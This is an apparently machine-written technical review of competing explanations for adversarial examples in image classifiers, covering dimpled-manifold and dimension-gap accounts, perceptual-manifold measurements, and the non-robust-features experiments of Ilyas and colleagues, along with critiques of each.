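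Under these assumptions, the part of each wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes. Its squared length is about ℓ/d. At an input x in P, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is the sum of these leftover pieces over the k units that are active (those with a positive input), each multiplied by its output weight. Because the pieces are random, their squared lengths approximately add up to kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues proved that the length of the perpendicular gradient is at least

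√( kℓ / (2md) ),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and nearly all directions are off the manifold, this is about 0.5. For a score of 1, a gradient of that size suggests that a perturbation of length 2 might be enough to change the label, while a typical input with 3,072 numbers of size around 1 has a length of about 55.

A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will succeed, so they also proved a theorem about the perturbation itself. With high probability, the label of x changes under some perturbation perpendicular to P of length at most

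8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights favour the other label. The direction of the perturbation is the same for every input, apart from its sign. They also argue that scores near the boundary remain small, because the logistic loss has almost no gradient left once every training example has a moderately large score. The perturbation therefore becomes tiny relative to the input as the dimension grows.

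The guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), so for inputs as large as CIFAR-10 images it covers only networks with at most about eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and favour the other label, the bound for a score of 1 is about 45, close to the length of the input itself. The theorem is more useful as proof that the mechanism exists than as an estimate of how fragile a real network is.

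The mechanism suggests two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of β instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most β·√(2kℓ/m), so reducing β lowers this bound. Weight decay multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.0001 and 3,072 dimensions, about 44,000 steps would reduce the perpendicular gradient to at most 1/√d. Changing a score of 1 would then take a perturbation about as long as the input. These proofs concern the gradient and do not guarantee that the trained network is robust.

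Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy, smaller initial weights in the first layer, on three-layer networks. Their data were points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. With smaller weights, off-manifold and unrestricted attacks had to move points farther to change their classification, but the distance hardly changed for attacks restricted to the data's subspace. The theory predicts this, though both datasets lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, unlike photographs.

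### The gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension

Haldar and colleagues object that leftover initial weights matter only because training stops early. On data that the network can separate, the logistic loss keeps pushing the scores up, so the trained weights grow without limit and the untrained part, which stays the same, becomes negligible in the limit. The bound of Melamed and colleagues is consistent with this, since it is proportional to the score. But the growth slows drastically once the loss is small, so the initial weights can still matter in practice.

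The alternative account of Haldar and colleagues, in which each cluster of data has a small random offset outside the manifold, does not depend on the initial weights. They call the number of extra dimensions the gap between the intrinsic dimension (that of the data) and the ambient dimension (that of the input space). At the end of training, the first-layer weights are weighted sums of training inputs, so they include the offsets. The off-manifold perturbation in their proof points along

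y₁·ζ₁ + y₂·ζ₂ + … + y_q·ζ_q,

where ζᵢ is the off-manifold part of the offset of cluster i, yᵢ is its label, and q is the number of clusters.

This direction depends only on the data, which makes transfer easier to explain. Two networks trained on different samples from the same clusters would learn the same offsets, so the same perturbation would work on both. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, the perturbation comes from the random initial weights, so separately initialised networks should have nearly perpendicular perturbations that rarely transfer. Leftover initial weights could therefore make a network more fragile, but they cannot explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

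In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, and the networks remained vulnerable to perturbations off the manifold. Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the dimension without adding information. As the border widened, the L2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network became shorter, then levelled off. The border is identical in every picture, so it does not distinguish one cluster from another. However, the network could still use the border as a constant in its calculations, and an attacker can then alter that constant.

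For a more natural test, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. From 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks reached about 99% accuracy but became easier to fool as the resolution increased. This comparison is less clear than the one with grey borders, because the attacks used L∞ budgets, which allow larger L2 perturbations in images with more pixels. Their theory also predicts that on-manifold and off-manifold attacks have similar L2 lengths when the gap is large, so it doesn't explain why Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks on image classifiers had to go several times as far.

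### When classes overlap on the manifold

Methods that reduce the dimension of the data have not made models robust, as they should if spare dimensions cause adversarial examples. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, propose that networks need some of the low-variance directions and do not learn them well enough. For example, a model can distinguish most birds from insects by wing length, which varies widely, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. The model can tell these apart by whether they have a beak. Haldar, Xing and colleagues use "manifold" for the directions of high variance, so they would call having a beak, which varies little within each class, an off-manifold feature.

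Gradient descent learns such a feature slowly. Training is stable only if the step size is at most about 1/σ₁², where σ₁ is the standard deviation in the high-variance directions. In a direction with a smaller standard deviation σ₂, each step therefore removes only about (σ₂/σ₁)² of the remaining error. If σ₂ is a hundredth of σ₁, learning that direction takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Haldar and colleagues proved results of this kind for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. The loss falls quickly to a level that depends on how much the classes overlap, then falls slowly. A model can therefore appear fully trained while its boundary still passes too close to some of the data.

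This is nearly the opposite of Tanay and Griffin's diagnosis. They found that linear models became fragile by relying too much on low-variance directions, and recommended a stronger penalty on the weights. Haldar and colleagues think that networks rely on these directions too little, and recommend longer training. Both can be right about different data. A low-variance feature helps robustness if it separates the classes by more than the attacker is allowed to change the input, as a beak presumably does. If the separation is smaller than that, or exists only by chance in the training set, relying on the feature brings the boundary close enough to the data for the attacker to push inputs across it.

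Haldar and colleagues tested their idea by training ordinary networks for far longer than usual, without adversarial examples. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under PGD kept rising for hundreds more. With an approximate second-order method, which takes larger steps in flat directions, this accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and about 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60% at the usual budget of 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network, did not improve. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to such networks approaching a different boundary in the long run.

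Ordinary training usually leaves a CIFAR-10 network with almost no accuracy at this budget, so 60% would be remarkable. But Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail against very confident networks, and training for thousands of epochs at almost zero loss is likely to produce such confidence. PGD results alone don't show whether the boundary moved away from the data or the attack just failed to find it. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would be a much better test.

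## How much of the input space a model assigns to each class

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model describe what happens close to the data. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed an explanation that concerns the whole input space. They argue that a network assigns so much of this space to each class that any image lies close to inputs the network confidently classifies as a cat, a truck or any of its other classes.

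Salvatore and colleagues call the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence its perceptual manifold for that class. The name is loose because the set is not a thin surface. Confidence varies continuously, so each input in the set is surrounded by a small ball of others. Strictly speaking, every CIFAR-10 network's perceptual manifolds therefore have all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. They measured how evenly a sample of such inputs spreads over the available directions, which is different from dimension in this strict sense.

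### Sampling the region

To collect the sample, they ran something like a targeted attack with no perturbation budget.

1. Draw an image of pure noise, with every colour value chosen evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen class with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step along the gradient, and set any value that leaves the valid range back to its limit.
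4. Repeat until the network gives the class a probability above 0.9.

They did this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the cloud's covariance matrix, which are its variances along its main directions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

If three directions have equal variances of 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. If they are 1, 1 and 0.01, it is 2.02, although the cloud still extends in three directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues and shows that the usual estimate is too low when there are few samples.

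The two-nearest-neighbour method uses small neighbourhoods instead. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. On a surface of dimension d, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for 83% of samples in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high values as lower bounds. But Chun and colleagues found that noise in the data can make the method greatly overestimate the dimension.

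### The measurements

| Model and class | Dimensions of the input space | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, cats at CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| CLIP, trucks at CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | 11 | 2,652 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

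For CLIP, the two-nearest-neighbour method gave at least 412 dimensions for cats and 420 for trucks, compared with 21 and 23 for natural images. The ImageNet measurements used a confidence threshold of 0.8. The volume of a shape typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the last two columns "exponential misalignment" between machines and people. They suggest that it is relevant to AI alignment more generally.

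Nearly all the sampled images look like noise to a person. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" in place of a description such as "a photo of a bedroom". The search still found inputs that CLIP matched to the gibberish, and these also looked like noise, so the result is hard to attribute to anything CLIP has learned about bedrooms. CLIP may match noise to any text, or the measurement may mostly reflect the noise from which the search began.

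### Why a higher-dimensional region could be closer

Salvatore and colleagues link dimension to distance with a simplified model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions in a D-dimensional cube, and place both its centre and the starting image at random. The difference between the two points has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in every coordinate. In D − d directions the ellipsoid has no extent, so nothing shortens the distance there, and its expected square is

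(D − d)/6.

For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 510 when d = 10 and 2 when d = 3,060, so the distances are about 22.6 and 1.4.

The full formula has a second term for the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend:

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero but the second is about 468, so the ball is almost as far away as the ten-dimensional ellipsoid. A region therefore has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything. The participation ratio contains no information about width, since doubling the size of a cloud multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount.

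A perceptual manifold could also come close to every image while occupying little of the cube, if it consisted of thin sheets or threads running through the whole cube. The ten manifolds cannot each fill most of the cube, even if all ten have a participation ratio near 3,060, because no input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once.

The measured distances follow the predicted trend. Salvatore and colleagues recorded the squared L2 distance between each noise image and the point where the search ended. It was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional perceptual manifolds, which means that a typical colour value changed by 0.44 of its range, and it fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. These figures are upper bounds on the true distances, because the search may miss the nearest point.

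### Eighteen networks compared

If the size of these regions causes adversarial examples, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The participation ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In the most robust networks, it averaged around 250 across classes, still about 25 times the value for natural images. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

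A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 60.04% robust accuracy, these were horses and dogs, whose classes had participation ratios of 289 and 307. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, they were deer, dogs and horses, with ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from higher-dimensional classes still looked like noise. Samples from the most robust ImageNet networks showed textures and parts of objects.

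Other measurements suggest the resemblance to natural images is limited. Natural images have much more power in coarse patterns than in fine ones, while samples from ordinary networks had about equal power at every scale, like white noise. Samples from robust networks fell in between, but their main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. Robust networks seem to have narrower class regions, but mostly not along the directions in which photographs vary.

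### How far the samples travel

The search starts from noise that varies across all 3,072 dimensions. If an ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, the final image is still almost entirely the original noise, so the set of final images will look high-dimensional whatever the shape of the class's region.

The reported figures fit this closely. For noise that varies equally in all D directions, N samples give a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 and over 130,000, nearly what they would have found without running the search. The starting noise has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction, and the variances they plot for ordinary networks cluster around 0.1.

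The participation ratio can reveal little here because it depends on how far the images move, as well as on how many directions they move in. Suppose a network moves every noise image a distance of 1, in a random combination of the same ten directions. The final images would still have a participation ratio of about 3,058. If the squared distance were 600 instead, with the same ten directions and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the ratio would be about 20. Samples that travel further from the noise will therefore tend to have a lower participation ratio, so the correlation between dimension and distance is partly built into the method.

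An informal online critique instead started the search from uniformly coloured images and found a participation ratio of about 3. A uniform colour has three values that can vary, so we would expect this result if the samples keep the dimension of the set of images they started from.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from natural images. Across networks, the distances to the "truck" region were closely related to those from noise, and slightly shorter. This supports their claim that noise can reasonably replace natural images when measuring distance, but it does not separate a region's dimension from its distance.

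The fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 is another complication. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust ImageNet networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 85% or more. Robust networks must therefore be unusually confident to reach the threshold, which probably makes the search travel further and so lowers the measured dimension. The search also sometimes needed added noise or momentum to succeed, mostly on the more robust networks, so the procedure was not the same for every network.

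A slight change to almost any noise image can make an ordinary network assign it to any class, while a robust network requires a large, structured change. The two networks therefore classify inputs far from the data in substantially different ways. But this difference is nearly a restatement of robustness, using noise images instead of photographs, and it does not show that a region's high dimension makes a network fragile.

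### An earlier measurement with random slices

A method that does not depend on a cloud of noise gives similarly high dimensions. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for inputs that the model assigns to a given class, starting from a training image of another class and moving only within a random flat slice of the input space. Two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space around them. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. The dimension of the class's region can therefore be estimated from the smallest slice in which the search reliably reaches 50% confidence. For every CIFAR-10 class, fewer than 72 random directions were enough, which puts the region's dimension above 3,000.

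This estimate also depends on both a region's shape and its distance. For a curved region, the underlying theorem uses how wide the region appears from the starting image, and that width shrinks with distance. A ball of radius R whose centre is at distance L has an effective dimension of about D·(R/L)². In CIFAR-10's space, that would be about 3,010 if the centre were 1.01 radii away and 31 if it were ten radii away. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the region is far away.

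The trends that Fort and colleagues found also conflict with the rule that lower dimension is better. Class regions had higher dimension in networks that were wider or trained on more images. They also had higher dimension in networks that better withstood random noise and common image corruptions, the opposite of the later result for adversarial robustness. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had learned nothing general about the classes, had lower-dimensional regions than networks trained on the correct labels. Averaging several networks' predictions, however, improved accuracy and lowered the dimension.

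These networks were not adversarially trained, and the two studies measured dimension differently, so both sets of results can be correct. But adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, including its confidence and how smooth its gradients look, so comparing existing networks cannot show which change produces robustness. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional class regions, then check with AutoAttack whether they had become more robust.

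### Whether people's categories are so small

The claim of misalignment also depends on the figure for people, which Salvatore and colleagues obtained from natural photographs. A collection's photographs of cats are only a small part of what a person would confidently call a cat. People still recognise a cat in a grainy picture, and the grain can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Adding independent noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise their participation ratio from 10 to about 40, and stronger noise would raise it further. The online critique reports a figure of about 250 by both measures for noisy pictures that were still recognisable, which is about the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

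Fort and colleagues gave the participation ratio of a class of CIFAR-10 photographs as 260, but a later estimate was about 10. The figure of 260 cannot be right if they used the standard formula, because they also found that about 98 directions hold 90% of a class's variance, which limits the ratio to about 121. The later estimate is therefore more credible.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people more directly, by asking people to label pictures. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently labelled differently. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to split it from another network, while the majority choice of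 other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. No network matched people far more often than the others, although the design allowed for that. The design only fixed the average across the four networks at 50%, since exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matches each answer.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. However, 17 networks, all fairly robust, may be too few and too similar to reveal a moderate trend, and Reznik and colleagues did not test whether agreement varied with the dimension of the networks' class regions. Still, the result is evidence against taking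 the few recognisable deer and horses as a sign that a network's categories steadily get closer to people's as it becomes more robust.

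## The case that adversarial examples reflect features of the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data itself, whereas the explanations so far attribute them to places where natural data leaves a model unconstrained. The researchers argue that ordinary image collections contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the labels of new images, and that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them. If this is right, a network that classifies a slightly altered photograph of a dog as a frog is responding to a pattern that does distinguish frogs from dogs in photographs.

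### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y of 1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

which means that it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

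E[ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, A and B. A has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. B has means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacker may change each number by up to 0.2.

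| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 84.1% | 99.99997% |
| Usefulness, after scaling | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy under attack | 78.8% | 0.00003% |
| Robust usefulness | 0.57 | −0.98 |

B predicts the class much better than A does, because B's class means are five standard deviations from zero and A's are only one. But changing B by 0.2 moves it from one class's mean to the other's.

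Without an attack, the best linear classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 250 for B. A typical member of the first class then scores 1 + 25 = 26, almost all of it from B. The attack lowers this score by 0.2 + 50 = 50.2, to −24.2, so the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. The best linear classifier under attack uses only A. Its standard accuracy is only 84.1%, but its robust accuracy is 78.8%. Ilyas and colleagues likewise attribute the usual drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training to the loss of predictive but fragile information.

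Useful, non-robust features are harder to find in real pictures. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, examined the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The directions that carried fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both highly useful and fragile. Goh could construct a useful, non-robust feature by adding up many weak, fragile directions, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

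Goh also found a construction that exposes a flaw in the definition. It adds A from the example to ten times U, a number that is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum still correlates with the label (its usefulness is 0.58), but an attacker who changes A and U by 0.2 each can shift it by 2.2 and reverse the correlation. The sum therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its usefulness comes from A, which is robust, and nearly all its fragility comes from U.

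The definition also counts any function of the input as a feature, including a trained network's own score. If a network is accurate but an attacker can fool it on almost every input, its score correlates with the label on natural data, and an attack reverses the correlation. The score is then a useful, non-robust feature in the formal sense. Because one such network is enough to show that these features exist, experiments are needed to show that they are patterns in the data.

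### A dataset that makes ordinary training more robust

If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, removing those features from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose which features to keep.

1. Train a ResNet-50 network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
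2. For each training picture x, record the activations g(x) in the network's last layer before the output. These are the features on which the network bases its answer.
3. Pick another training picture at random, and change its pixels by gradient descent until its activations nearly match g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network in the ordinary way on these "robustified" pictures, then test it on ordinary photographs.

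The random starting picture is unrelated to the label of x, so any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the starting picture and be useless for predicting that label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another dataset the same way from an ordinary network's activations.

| Training data | Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
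|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified pictures | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control pictures | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

At the smaller budget, ordinary training thus produced a robust accuracy of about 4% on the original pictures and 48% on the robustified ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Discussion and Author Responses* that adversarial examples are not caused entirely by gradient descent, batch normalisation or any other standard component, because the network trained on robustified pictures had all of these and was still more robust. This robustness does not seem to be due to a weak attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps of PGD and tried a different loss, and accuracy never fell by more than two points, though they could not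 test it with AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

The new network is still much less robust than the one used to make its training pictures, partly because those pictures look unusual. When the training pictures were made from noise instead of photographs, the new network's accuracy at the smaller budget was 77% on those pictures, 62% on new pictures made in the same way and 48% on ordinary test photographs.

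The result shows that a dataset can make a network robust without any change to the training method. It is weaker evidence that photographs contain non-robust features that the procedure filtered out, because the procedure used a robust network to generate every picture and may have added information as well as removing it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They obtained the same results with new networks of different designs, so the pictures do not simply encode the first network's weights.

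### Training on labels that look wrong

Their other experiment asks whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs.

1. Train a network C on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, choose a target label t. In the random-target version, t is any class, chosen by chance. In the fixed-target version, it is always the next class on the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
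3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make C assign t to the picture.
4. Store the altered picture with t as its label. To a person it is still a dog, and the label "frog" looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes of animal, with an L2 budget of 3.

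| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44% on another set of test pictures, which a different group had collected to check CIFAR-10 results.

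The fixed-target score is lower, but it is the stronger evidence. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature starts with no correlation with the new labels. The attack moves it by 0.1 towards each target, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn from this weak correlation and classify real cats correctly without using any non-robust feature. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would label cats as dogs in the test.

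In the CIFAR-10 version with fixed targets, the label on every picture also contradicts its visible content. A network that learned to recognise dogs from the pictures labelled "frog" would call every test dog a frog. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned mostly from what the perturbations changed, even though it could have learned a clear and perfectly consistent visible pattern. To measure how often the network followed that visible pattern, Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels by one class, as in the training set. Its accuracy on the shifted labels was 16.2%.

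When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct test labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Perturbations of this size seldom change a robust network's answer, so they gave the new network little to learn from besides the visible dog.

The example with A and B shows how wrong labels can produce a good classifier. If we swap the two labels and move both numbers by 0.2 towards the new label, inputs now labelled 1 have a mean of −0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. A classifier trained on these inputs gives A a weight of −0.8, which is wrong for real data, and B a weight of 250, which is right. On unaltered inputs, B's contribution outweighs A's, and the classifier gets only about one answer in a million wrong.

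This is a serious problem for the theory that adversarial perturbations only exploit chance patterns in a particular training sample, as in Tanay and Griffin's overfitted linear models. Changing an image along a direction that separates the training images by chance can fool a network, but learning that direction would not help the network classify new photographs.

### The prediction about transfer

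The features account simply explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on different photographs of the same classes tend to learn the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of these patterns will affect them all. The dimpled manifold model has no comparable explanation.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, then measured their accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The designs with the highest accuracy were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The pattern also held for attacks aimed at a particular wrong label. However, five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for reasons unrelated to the data.

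In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and from which new networks could not learn the classes. Engstrom and colleagues took this as support for the link between transfer and useful features. They replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from such features, so fixing every defect in training would not remove the problem. They also acknowledged that some useful features may be learnable only by certain network designs, which would fit the uneven transfer between model families.

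### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also study a case simple enough for proofs. The two classes are equally common, and inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ and covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and labels an input x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. The example with A and B fits this setup, with variances of 1 and 0.0004.

The data defines its own measure of distance here, the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change δ in standard deviations:

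√( δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ).

A change of 0.2 to A has a length of 0.2 in the measure the classifier has learned, but the same change to B has a length of 10. Both changes have a length of 0.2 in the adversary's L2 norm. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to this mismatch, since a change that is small in the L2 norm can be very large in the classifier's measure.

Their first theorem gives the extra loss that an adversary causes when a penalty of strength C discourages long perturbations. If the variances along the main directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, the extra loss is the sum over all directions of

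( C·vᵢ / (C·vᵢ − 1) )² − 1.

For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With C = 1, the extra loss is 6 for variances of 2 and 2, and about 36 for variances of 1.2 and 2.8. However, this loss measures how badly the fitted distribution describes the perturbed inputs, not how many labels change. The formula does not include the class means, so even a direction in which the classes are identical adds to the supposed vulnerability.

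A further theorem concerns training against the adversary, for small budgets and in a slightly simplified form of the problem. The learner still finds the true means, but it replaces the covariance matrix with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.01, the variance of A hardly changes, while that of B rises from 0.0004 to about 0.012. The weight on B then falls from 250 times the weight on A to about 8 times. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier treat precise but fragile measurements as if they were noisy.

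The example also connects the features account with boundary tilting. By Tanay and Griffin's measure, the ordinary classifier's boundary is tilted by 84°, though the classifier has not overfitted. The boundary leans towards a low-variance direction because that direction predicts the label. With the altered covariance matrix, the tilt falls to 77°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version of this improvement for the worst choice of class means, and suggest it as a reason the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful.

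Results for Gaussian data may not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a task with Gaussian data in which a classifier trained on examples perturbed by an arbitrarily strong adversary can still reach perfect standard accuracy, even if the perturbations leave almost all the examples effectively mislabelled. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs do not have this property.

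### Rival readings of the wrong-label experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the result could come from faint robust features in the perturbations. Goh trained a classifier using only the ten linear features of a robust linear model, whose robustness can be calculated exactly. The classifier correctly labelled 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs after training on the random-target pictures, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target pictures, which is worse than guessing.

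Leakage therefore explains part of the random-target result. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% is for Restricted ImageNet, and the full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Robust features from a deep network might explain more of the result. Goh found no leakage in the fixed-target pictures and accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of that result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version specifically to avoid leakage.

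Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was learning from the old one's errors and that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and had it label the training pictures. He discarded every picture it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered pictures with wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

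In another version of the experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that labels from a trained model leak information about that model, and that the wrong-label experiment is a special case of distillation.

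Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was close to their own view. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. Someone who learns from that error learns a real, if unreliable, fact about frogs. If the old network's features did not work on new photographs, a copy of them would not work either. They added that matching a deep network's answers on some set of inputs does not generally reproduce the network. As evidence, they pointed to Nakkiran's examples, which were labeled with the old network's answers, but networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

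The reply convincingly shows that whatever passes from the old network to the new one must generalise. In the fixed-target pictures, unlike Wallace's, the labels follow mechanically from the true class, so they contain no information about the old network's errors, and only the perturbations can pass on what it learned. However, the clothing experiment shows that a network's knowledge of digits can pass through pictures that contain no digits. Perturbations can teach a new network about frogs, but this does not prove that the same faint patterns occur in photographs of frogs.

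Shamir and colleagues later interpreted the experiment geometrically, using cats and guacamole as the two classes. In their dimpled manifold model, the old network's boundary runs a small distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and labels it "guacamole", and moves each bowl of guacamole up by 2ε and labels it "cat". A new network must place its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. If it leaves a gap of ε in both cases, its boundary runs ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole, where the old one was, so it classifies unaltered pictures correctly.

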